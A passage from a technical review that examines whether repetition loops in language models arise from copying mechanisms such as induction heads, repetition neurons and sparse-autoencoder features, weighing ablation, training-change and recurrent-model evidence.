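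Middle-layer neurons can influence heads in later layers by changing the vectors those heads use to compute their queries. Neurons in the last layer have no heads after them, so at a given step they can only change the final scores, which may be enough to make a copied token the most probable.

### Why matching layers don't show what causes what

Hiraoka and Inui also used the same looping texts from the three English models to look for two kinds of attention heads. They counted a head as an induction head if it gave more than half of its attention to the tokens that come next in the loop. If it gave more than half to earlier copies of the current token, they called it a *self-finding head*, another name for a same-token head.

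In Gemma-2B, repetition neurons and induction heads peaked in two of the same places, and self-finding heads also peaked in one of them. But the largest group of induction heads was in layer 14 of 18, while the largest group of repetition neurons was in layer 18. In Pythia and LLaMA, induction heads and repetition neurons did not align strongly, although some of the neurons' early-layer peaks coincided with peaks of self-finding heads. Hiraoka and Inui infer that neurons in earlier layers respond to self-finding heads, while those in later layers have other roles.

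Matching layers can't confirm a relay from heads to neurons. A neuron in layer 18 can read what a head added to the residual stream in layer 14, so a relay could produce this gap, but so could two unrelated mechanisms. Heads and neurons in the same layer might both depend on an earlier previous-token head without affecting each other. The alignment in Gemma-2B is therefore weak evidence for a relay, and the lack of alignment in the other two models is weak evidence against one.

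A component can't affect earlier layers within a single generation step, but it can over several steps. For example, a last-layer neuron can help determine the next token, which then passes through every layer of the model.

The 50% threshold may also leave out important heads. A head that gives 60% of its attention to the first token and 40% to the correct match doesn't count, even if its output strongly favours the loop token.

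### Whether the neurons lie downstream of induction heads

In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Nhi Hoai Doan, Hiraoka and Inui disabled neurons and heads in the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. They scored its neurons in the same way and disabled 250 at a time in the first, middle or last fifth of the layers.

They first tested the model on five classification tasks with ten labelled examples each. One was Crosbie and Shutova's Repetition task. In the others, the model had to recognize patterns such as "V D D D" (recursion) and "X B V B X" (centre-embedding), or word pairs such as a fruit followed by an animal. The table shows how many percentage points the model lost in recall, the share of true patterns it labelled correctly. Disabling neurons in the first fifth of the layers had almost no effect.

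| Task | Middle neurons disabled | Late neurons disabled | Top 3% of induction heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 4 | 43 | 77 |
| Recursion | 2 | 56 | 77 |
| Centre-embedding | 7 | 68 | 75 |
| Fruit and animal | 2 | 38 | 53 |
| Vegetable and vehicle | 5 | 59 | 63 |

When Doan and colleagues disabled the late neurons and the induction heads together, recall fell by more than 90% in three of the five tasks. They interpret this as a cascade in which induction heads detect repeated structure and then activate the repetition neurons.

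But if the neurons only relayed the heads' output, disabling both would do no more harm than disabling the heads alone, and the loss in the repetition task would stay at 77 points. Suppose instead that the heads and neurons contribute independently and that recall starts at 100%. Disabling the heads would leave 23%, and disabling the neurons too would leave 57% of that, or about 13%, a loss of 87 points. The observed losses above 90% are closer to this second prediction.

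This doesn't rule out a relay, because Doan and colleagues disabled only 3% of the heads. The remaining heads could still have sent the neurons a weaker signal, and disabling the neurons would then do more damage. Recall on true patterns also falls whenever the model starts to favour the other label for any reason.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues cites work by Doan and colleagues as suggesting that repetition neurons often function downstream of induction heads. Doan and colleagues do propose this order, and it is plausible, but their experiments don't establish it. They never recorded the neurons' activity with the heads disabled, and they combined the two ablations only in the classification tasks, which don't require repetition. They acknowledge that they inferred the neurons' roles only from changes in performance, and they recommend tracing activity through the model.

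Doan and colleagues disabled one kind of component at a time on looping texts. Disabling the late neurons from the onset of repetition reduced it by up to 40%. Disabling the middle neurons also reduced repetition but hardly affected classification, whereas disabling induction heads affected both. If the middle neurons passed on everything that induction heads detect, disabling them should have made the model much worse at classification. The middle neurons may have a narrower role in producing repeated text, or, as Doan and colleagues suggest, later layers may compensate for their loss during classification.

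The late neurons evidently do much more than support repetition. When the model translated into English without examples, disabling them lowered its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, by 6 to 12 points. Disabling the middle neurons changed the score by less than one point. Doan and colleagues also measured the proportion of distinct word pairs in the translations, which should rise if the text becomes less repetitive. The proportion fell in all 12 comparisons, by at most 0.005 for the middle neurons and by up to 0.07 for the late ones. Part of the reduction in loops may therefore come from general damage to the model, at least when the late neurons are disabled.

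### Neurons that respond to repetition and oppose it

A neuron can also become more active during repetition because it counteracts the repetition. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied such neurons and directly tested whether they depend on induction heads.

These *entropy neurons* are in the last layer. They lengthen the final vector, mostly in directions that hardly affect the logits. The model then rescales the vector to a standard size before computing the logits, which shrinks the vector's components in all other directions. This brings the logits closer together and makes the probabilities more even, but barely changes the ranking of the tokens.

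Stolfo and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on 100-token passages, each followed by an exact copy. One entropy neuron became much more active during the copy. When they held its activity at its average from the first occurrence of the passage, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally makes the model less certain about copied tokens. In ordinary text that repeated a six-token phrase, entropy fell by up to 20%.

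They then disabled the three heads with the highest prefix-matching scores by forcing them to attend only to the first token. The neuron's activity fell almost to its level before the repetition, while disabling other heads from the same layers had little effect. Disabling the strongest induction head caused most of the drop, reducing the neuron's activity from about 9 to about 4.

When Stolfo and colleagues instead replaced that head's output with its average over repeated text, the activity dropped only to about 8. The average contains no information about which word comes next, so the neuron seems to respond to a general signal that the text is repeating. This signal probably reaches the neuron through other components, because disabling the heads lowered its activity overall even though their outputs often directly reduced it.

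This is good evidence that induction heads can activate neurons in later layers, but the neuron has the opposite role from the one Hiraoka and Inui propose. It would rarely end a loop under greedy decoding, since it hardly changes which token ranks first, but under sampling it would make the model more likely to leave the loop. A search for neurons whose activity rises when repetition begins could still select it.

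Work on protein language models, which treat amino acids as tokens, also shows that higher activity during repetition doesn't reveal whether a neuron promotes copying. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied how two of these models fill in a hidden amino acid when a protein contains the same segment twice. In the middle layers, induction heads drove the correct prediction, while neurons that were more active inside repeats had an inhibitory effect. These models fill gaps rather than write text from left to right, so the result may not carry over to loops. Still, the neurons that Hiraoka and Inui switched off must have promoted repetition on balance, but could have included some that opposed it.

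### Repetition features

A single neuron may also be the wrong unit to study. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (2026) compared every neuron's activity with a repetition score in two protein models and found no neuron with an unusually strong correlation. A direction in the combined activity of many neurons matched repetition better.

Researchers look for such directions with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from a few directions at a time, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Each direction is a feature. Adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream strengthens the feature, and subtracting one weakens it.

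In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Junchi Yao, Shu Yang and colleagues used this method on GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They chose layers with induced prompts, such as a sentence that repeats the name "Jack". They then strengthened the features in those layers and kept the ones that raised a score for repeated words to at least 0.4. In layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, these features affected the score as follows.

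| Prompts | Normal | Features strengthened | Features weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for lists | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary questions | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

Strengthening the features has a large effect partly because Yao and colleagues selected them for that effect. A feature that can cause repetition may not be active in natural loops. Weakening them is the better test, but on ordinary questions there was little repetition to remove. The score also counts any reuse of a word, which lists often require, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean fewer loops.

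The features that Yao and colleagues found with more than one set of questions concerned names, time and mathematics. Strengthening a feature for names might keep the model producing names until it runs out of new ones, which would be an independent but artificial source of repetition.

In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) collected outputs in which a model had naturally begun to repeat endlessly, and compared each repeated token's feature activity at its first and last occurrence. Using the same token ensured that the difference didn't come from the word itself. In Qwen3-8B, one of the features that increased most was near zero in normal text and rose sharply around the start of a loop. Weakening such features in loop-prone outputs reduced repetition, and strengthening them in normal outputs caused it. This is stronger evidence than that of Yao and colleagues, because the features that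 affect repetition are also active in natural loops.

The same features were active during harmful and useful repetition, although the Qwen Team had expected them to differ. In the useful cases, the model restated a question as instructed or copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. The context contained only one earlier copy each time, and the model stopped when it reached the end. High activity in these features therefore indicates copying in general, and something else must determine whether the copying stops. Induction heads could cause the activity in these features, since they also need only one earlier copy. Self-finding heads could cause it too, and the Qwen Team didn't disable either kind of head.

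Most of these components are in the middle and late layers, but signs of repetition may appear earlier. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*, detected such signs in early layers, though mostly in loops they had induced with adversarial images or prompts.

### Separating a relay from an independent source

The most direct experiment would feed the text of a recorded natural loop back into the model, disable only the induction heads, and measure the activity of the repetition neurons and features. If the model instead wrote new text with those heads disabled, the loop might end, and the neurons would then become less active simply because nothing was repeating.

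Suppose a neuron's activity is 1 before the loop and 5 during it. If it falls to 2 when researchers block the induction heads' matches, three-quarters of its rise depended on those heads. If it stays at 5, the neuron's input comes from elsewhere. The experiment should block self-finding heads separately, since they can also indicate that a token has occurred before. Mahaut and Franzon found that many heads contribute a little to natural loops, so a neuron that stays active may still depend on heads outside the blocked group.

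A fall in the neurons' activity would show that they receive the signal, but not that the loop depends on them. To test that, researchers could block the heads' matches and restore the neurons' activity to its level during the loop. If the loop token regains most of its lead over its strongest competitor, the neurons carry much of the heads' effect. If it regains little, the heads work mainly through other routes, perhaps by adding directly to the logits. The opposite test would leave the heads unchanged and hold the neurons' activity at its level from before the loop.

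Some middle-layer neurons come before induction heads, so experiments also need to test whether these neurons affect the heads. If holding the neurons at their earlier activity makes the heads attend less to their matches, the neurons help control the copying.

To test whether any of these components start a loop, researchers would have to examine the text before the second copy begins. They could compare texts that are about to loop with similar texts that are not, and look for neurons or features that already differ. If these components do start loops, suppressing them at that point should prevent loops. Hiraoka and Inui, and later Doan and colleagues, began suppressing components at the onset, when the first copy was already in the context and available to the induction heads.

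## Models trained differently or built without attention heads

An ablation removes a part that the network has learned to rely on, and the resulting damage could always explain some of what is observed. Changing the training or the design avoids this problem because the model never learns to copy in the usual way. If loops are copying, such a model should loop differently from an ordinary one. Several experiments have changed how models copy, some drastically, but most measured copying and did not count loops.

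### Training that ignores copyable tokens

A model normally learns from its prediction error, or *loss*, at every position in its training text. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested a training method called HAPAX, which ignores the loss on the second token of any adjacent pair that has already appeared in the context, because a strict induction head could have supplied that token. If each word is a token, then in "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat still", HAPAX ignores the loss on the second "cat" and the second "sat". The model still reads those words, but it doesn't learn from predicting them.

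An ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion parameters, were trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens using the Pythia models' settings. The HAPAX model's training ignored 31.7% of the positions. A stricter variant also counted similar tokens as matches, such as "National" with and without a leading space, and ignored 52.5%.

To measure copying, they showed each model 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and checked whether it predicted the last one. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, and the stricter variant's was 89% lower. Having less text to learn from doesn't explain this. They checked with a control model, trained for the first 5,000 steps, that ignored the same number of randomly chosen positions.

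| Model at step 5,000 | Accuracy at copying random tokens | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random positions ignored | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The HAPAX model's high loss comes largely from repeated words. Şahin and colleagues found that it predicted better than the ordinary model at the positions they checked where copying couldn't help. It could also still learn from examples in the prompt. On 34 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5% against the ordinary model's 20.6%. When the examples never contained the right answer, it did better than the ordinary model, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Many ablated models are damaged more broadly than this.

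HAPAX also reduced the number of attention heads with high prefix-matching scores. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 0.8 at some point in training, while only one did in the HAPAX model. Two more pairs of models, with different random seeds, gave similar counts.

The closest thing to a measurement of looping is a small test of free generation. Şahin and colleagues gave each model 20-token openings, had it generate up to 128 more tokens, and used GPT-4o-mini to grade the fluency of 100 continuations per model. GPT-4o-mini graded 84% of the ordinary model's continuations as not fluent, and the examples show that model repeating itself early on. The HAPAX model generated somewhat fluent text "70% more times". Since at most 16% of the ordinary model's continuations were that fluent, the HAPAX figure is at most about 27% if the increase is relative, or 86% if it is in percentage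 points.

This suggests that the HAPAX model loops less, but it doesn't measure how often the model loops. A grader also marks down text that is incoherent without being repetitive, and a limit of 128 tokens misses loops that start later. The test didn't include the control with random positions ignored. Şahin and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could count exact loops in the models' output.

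### What HAPAX teaches besides copying less

HAPAX penalizes copying, although Şahin and colleagues describe it as reducing the pressure to copy. After the second "The" in the example, an induction head would favour "cat". If the next word is "cat", the position doesn't count toward the loss, so the copied token is wrong at every position that does count. The model can therefore lower its loss by making that token less likely.

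A model that learned this perfectly would never write the same pair of tokens twice in one context, so it could never loop, whatever causes loops in ordinary models. The training would discourage repetition neurons as much as induction heads, and it could also create new components that suppress repetition.

There are signs that the HAPAX model learned to suppress repetition. Its accuracy on repeated Wikipedia text rose early in training and then fell, which Şahin and colleagues attribute to a growing incentive not to repeat. Of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the logit of the token an induction head would copy, compared with two in the ordinary model.

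Fewer loops under HAPAX would therefore show that looping depends on what training rewards, but not which component is responsible. It would be more informative if the HAPAX model looped as often as the ordinary one despite its weak induction heads and the penalty on repetition, because that would be strong evidence against the copying explanation. The graded samples give no sign that it does. Concept induction heads, which copy meanings, are also an unlikely cause of the difference between the two models, because they developed about equally in both.

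Şahin and colleagues tried a more targeted experiment before settling on HAPAX. They left the loss on repeated tokens unchanged and tried to stop only the induction heads from forming. In one version, they penalized the prefix-matching attention pattern on the training text. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the model still learned to copy random tokens by attending one position further along.

In "The cat sat on", for example, a previous-token head could copy information about "sat" to the position of "on". A later head could then retrieve "sat" from there without attending to "sat" itself. A low prefix-matching score is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't copy.

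In another version, they reset the weights of any head whose score exceeded 0.3, and a model with 160 million parameters developed about three times as many induction heads as usual. Training on ordinary text evidently rewards copying so strongly that a network will learn to do it somehow. This makes it hard to remove induction heads through training without also changing what the training rewards.

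### Copying through a separate output

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, took the opposite approach and made copying easier. In the web text they used for training, about 60% of tokens already appear earlier in their context. They gave transformers a second output that predicts the next token by pointing to an earlier position. The final prediction mixes the two outputs:

p(v) = (1 − λ) · p_vocabulary(v) + λ · p_copy(v)

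Here v is a possible next token, p_vocabulary is the usual prediction, and p_copy is the total weight on all earlier positions that contain v. The model sets λ, the share given to copying, at each step. In one of the small models, λ averaged 0.09.

Godey and Artzi tested the largest models, which had 1.7 billion parameters, on random sequences repeated once and counted the heads with a prefix-matching score above 0.3. On the shortest sequences, the copy-paste models had four such heads, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15. Yet the copy-paste models with access to the whole context copied almost perfectly at every length. On sequences of 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model did worse than if it had given every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

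Copy-paste models could help distinguish two explanations of loops that are usually hard to separate. They should loop less if loops depend on induction heads in particular, but at least as much if loops depend on how well a model copies, unless they have also learned when to stop copying. Godey and Artzi didn't measure looping, and their benchmark scores don't show how often the models looped, because a wrong answer counts the same whether or not it loops. Their test of instruction following also used a repetition penalty, a decoding setting that discourages loops.

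A simple comparison of loop rates would also be confounded. Copy-paste models predict text better in general, including tokens they don't copy, and better prediction alone may reduce looping.

Changing the adjustable share λ would be a cleaner test. Suppose that at some step of a loop, the vocabulary output gives the loop token a probability of 0.30 and its strongest competitor 0.40, while the copy output gives them 0.95 and 0. With λ at 0.5, the loop token gets 0.625 and the competitor 0.20, so the loop continues. With λ at zero, the competitor is more likely. Researchers could keep λ at zero throughout a natural loop without disabling any attention head. If most loops ended, that would be strong evidence that copying sustains them in these models. The result would be harder to interpret if they continued, because the remaining induction heads might still be copying.

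### Repetition within documents and repetition of documents

Changing the training text is another way to change copying, but the evidence looks contradictory. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on more repetitive text write more repetitive text. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) found that repeated training data damages induction heads, which should reduce loops if induction heads cause them.

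The two studies define repetition differently. Li and colleagues measured it within each training text, as the share of adjacent word pairs that duplicate an earlier pair. By this measure, a 200-token output made up entirely of a repeating 25-token cycle would score 87%. The researchers sorted the texts in each of five datasets by this score, split each dataset into six equal parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Within every dataset, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the models amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

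When training data is sorted by repetition, the most repetitive parts may also contain more lists, legal formulas or tables. Training on those might make a model loop more for reasons other than the repetition. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B gave a similar result, which is equally inconclusive.

| Fine-tuning text | Repetition in that text | Repetition in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca (instructions and answers) | 5.5% | 15.1% |
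| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia | 10.3% | 54.1% |

Alpaca differs from Wikipedia in much more than repetition. Its short answers also teach a model to finish, for example.

Hernandez and colleagues trained models many times on some documents without changing the documents themselves. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens. In a typical run, 90% of these were new and the other 10% came from a small set of repeated text. A few repetitions or very many did little harm, but an intermediate number was surprisingly damaging. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times harmed a model with 800 million parameters about as much as halving its size.

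Repeated training data hurt copying more than general performance. With 3% repeated data and the most harmful number of repetitions, models predicted ordinary text about as well as models up to 15% smaller. On a paragraph of *Harry Potter* copied 11 times, some did only as well as models a third of their size. Prefix-matching scores also fell more than general performance did. The damage peaked at about the point where the models had memorized the repeated text, and Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorizing it used up much of the models' capacity.

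*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) defines two quantities that help to reconcile the studies. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. *Reliability* is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the ten words "red fox ran red fox hid old owl old owl", four repeat an earlier word, so the frequency is 0.4. Of those four, only "red" and "old" are followed by the same word as before, so the reliability is 0.5. According to Vera Zúñiga, the paper shows that the frequency of repeated pairs governs whether induction heads form.

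Multiplying frequency by reliability gives the share of tokens that begin a repeated pair, here 0.2. This is close to the score Li and colleagues used to sort their data, which is 0.22 for the same ten words. An induction head is therefore most useful on their most repetitive texts. Training on a document 100 separate times doesn't change either quantity within each pass, but the model can memorize how the document continues, and copying is then less useful.

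The two findings are compatible, and both fit the copying explanation. Repetition within documents should strengthen copying and increase loops, while repetition of whole documents should weaken copying. But Li and colleagues' finding faces the same objection as HAPAX, in reverse, because training on repetitive text strengthens any component that makes repeated words more likely.

Hernandez and colleagues measured the loss on each of 12 consecutive copies of the *Harry Potter* paragraph. In most models the loss fell with every further copy, which is self-reinforcement. In the model trained with the worst number of repetitions in its data, the loss was much higher and didn't fall at all. Weak induction heads therefore coincided with a lack of self-reinforcement, as the copying explanation predicts. But the test supplied the repeated text, so it doesn't show how often such a model would start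 a loop on its own. The model could even loop more if it relied heavily on common phrases.

Li and colleagues also tested the role of attention with *repetition dropout*, which randomly hides repeated word sequences from the attention heads during training, with a separate random choice in each layer. The loss still counts the repeated words, so the model has to predict them with less help from earlier copies. This greatly reduced repetition in the output. Unlike HAPAX, repetition dropout doesn't make copied words wrong, so the result is better evidence that loops depend on learning to use earlier copies. But the method hides those copies from every head, so it can't isolate the role of induction heads.

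### Model size, training length and uncertainty

Models repeat themselves less when they are larger or trained for longer, although neither change removes induction heads. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models to list more items than there are right answers, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings. They used greedy decoding and classified each entry as correct, false or a repeat.

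Small Pythia models mostly repeated themselves when they ran out of answers, while larger ones gave false answers. On questions about people who don't exist, false answers rose from about 15% of the output in models under 1 billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, and repetition fell. Pythia-6.9B showed the same shift during training. After 2 to 4 billion tokens it mainly repeated entries, and later it gave more correct entries and more false ones. Instruction tuning usually had a similar effect.

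Ivgi and colleagues regard repetition as the simplest of several behaviours that an uncertain model falls back on. Within a single long answer, models tended to move from correct entries to false ones and then to repetition. Their measure covers more than looping, since an entry counts as a repeat even if it occurs only twice and has a new number in front of it. Making models larger reduces repetition only up to a point. In the OPT models that Li and colleagues tested, repetition dropped sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the model with 66 billion still repeated itself a lot.

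Whether a model falls back on repetition may depend on how much copying has to add to the loop token's logit. In the earlier example, adding 0.41 was enough to put a token with a probability of 0.20 ahead of one with 0.30. If the model instead gives the right continuation a probability of 0.90 and the loop token 0.01, copying has to add 4.5, about 11 times as much. A larger model could therefore loop less than a smaller one with equally strong induction heads, because it more often gives a good continuation a high probability.

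For the same reason, a fall in looping with model size or training isn't evidence against copying, though it is evidence against the idea that the strength of a model's induction heads alone determines how often it loops.

The early checkpoints are less useful for deciding whether loops come before induction heads. Pythia models are trained on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so 2 to 4 billion tokens correspond to roughly steps 1,000 to 2,000. In further runs by Şahin and colleagues with nearly the same settings, a measure that mostly reflects copying peaked at step 1,600 in the ordinary models. Pythia-6.9B was therefore most repetitive at about the time such models learn to copy. Mahaut and Franzon's finding that natural loops appear early in training would need equally precise timing to show that those loops don't involve copying.

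### Copying develops before its restraint

Repetition may also decline later in training because models learn to suppress copying. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", but early in training, Pythia models give a higher score to "John", the name that occurs twice. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M scored the right name higher in only 32% of cases, well below chance. Its accuracy later rose to nearly 100%. Meanwhile, its predictions of ordinary text improved steadily, so the overall loss did not reveal the problem.

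To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin selected heads that seemed to favour the repeated name. They replaced the output of these heads with its average over sentences without a repeated name, and the model's preference shifted towards the right answer. When they changed the name that these heads read at the first mention, the heads favoured the new name. This is good evidence that the heads copy a name from the context.

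They then identified the head that most suppressed the repeated name in the finished model and traced it back through training. In Pythia-160M, the head developed quickly, but only after the copying had developed.

| Training step | Attention to the second mention of the name | Direct effect on the name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| Final | 93.4% | −6.22 |

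Putting this head's final weights into the step-2,000 model closed 35% of the gap between the early and final preferences. The same change closed 68% and 41% of the gap in the two larger models tested.

If the same order holds for loops, a model should be most prone to them after it learns to copy but before it learns to restrain copying. The repetitive phase of Pythia-6.9B falls roughly in that period, but nobody has shown a connection. Dahiya and Blondin tested the choice between two names, not generated text.

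The heads in that study also don't behave like standard induction heads on this task. The last word of the prompt is "to", and the word that followed the earlier "to" was "the", so a head that matched the current word would favour "the", not "John". The result is therefore about copying in a broader sense. An easy way to extend it to loops would be to move the suppressing head's final weights into an early checkpoint and count natural loops before and after. If loops became rarer, suppression would partly explain the later decline, alongside better knowledge.

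### Models without attention heads

If loops require induction heads, a model with no attention heads should never loop. Recurrent and state-space models, such as RWKV and Mamba, have no attention heads, so they can be used to test this. With each token, they update a *state*, a fixed-size set of numbers that summarizes the text so far, and they have no direct access to earlier positions.

The finite-state argument applies to these models too, because a computer stores the state with limited precision. The state never grows, so the argument holds from the first token. But it is as weak in practice as it is for transformers, because a state of 1 million 16-bit numbers has about 10^4,800,000 possible values.

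A more realistic reason for these models to stay in a loop is that they forget the text before it. If the state retains 99% of its old content at each token, then after ten passes through a 25-token loop, the earlier text has only 8% of its original influence. The model then has little context except the loop. This would help keep the loop going even if the model never matched the current token with an earlier one.

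Recurrent models can also copy, however. In one simple design, the state is a matrix S, and each token updates it by

S ← S + v kᵀ

where v and k are vectors that the layer computes at that token. To read from the state, the layer multiplies it by a query vector q. Suppose that at "sat", k represents the preceding word, "cat", which an earlier layer can supply, and v represents "sat". When "cat" comes up again, its query matches k, and the layer retrieves v. This does the work of an induction head without attending to an earlier position.

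In this design, repetition reinforces itself because the state adds another copy of the pair each time the sentence appears. After five copies of the sentence, the retrieved signal is about five times as strong as after one. Designs that overwrite an old pair, or let it fade, limit this growth.

Trained models seem to do something similar. Vera Zúñiga cites a 2025 study of induction circuits by Junxuan Wang and colleagues that found substantial similarity between Pythia and Mamba. Recurrent models are generally weaker at copying, though, according to earlier work that Godey and Artzi cite. So if copying drives loops, self-reinforcement should be weaker in a recurrent model than in a transformer of the same size trained on the same text.

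Vera Zúñiga's census of 17 models includes such matched sets, but it can't test this prediction, because each model reads only the last two tokens. The table shows four similarly sized models trained on the Pile. The first column of figures gives the share of 96 random starts that ended with one token repeating endlessly. The second gives the share that reached the model's most common endpoint, whether or not the model stayed there.

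| Model | Type | Ended in one repeating token | Reached the most common endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Transformer | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | Transformer | 5% | 46% |
| RWKV-4-169M | Recurrent | 0% | 47% |
| Mamba-130M | State-space | 0% | 57% |

The census doesn't show that models without attention loop less. GPT-Neo is a transformer, but its result is much closer to those of RWKV and Mamba than to Pythia's. Models that don't end up repeating a single token still end in a longer cycle. Two tokens give a model almost nothing to copy, so the census mainly measures which token a model predicts after a fragment.

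The most common endpoint for both Pythia and RWKV is a line break, and they reach it about equally often. Their outcomes differ by little more than the next prediction, which is another line break for Pythia and something else for RWKV. Both models were trained on the same text, so the text alone doesn't determine the outcome, but they also differ in other ways, such as their training schedules. Vera Zúñiga didn't check whether these models loop when they read their full context, so the census provides no direct evidence about loops in ordinary use.

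A clear case of a looping Mamba model would refute the claim that every loop needs induction heads, since Mamba has none. It wouldn't rule out that every loop needs copying, because the model could have copied through its state. It also wouldn't show what causes loops in transformers, which might produce the same behaviour in a different way.

Researchers could test whether a recurrent model's loop is copying by letting the model repeat a sentence ten times, resetting its state, and giving it only the original prompt and the last few words of the loop. If the same cycle continued immediately, the model wouldn't need the earlier copies. If it wrote something else, but returned to the cycle when researchers restored the copies, the loop would depend on information about them in the state. Researchers could then remove individual word pairs from the state, such as the link from "cat" to "sat",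 to find out whether the model was retrieving the next word or its state had lost everything else.
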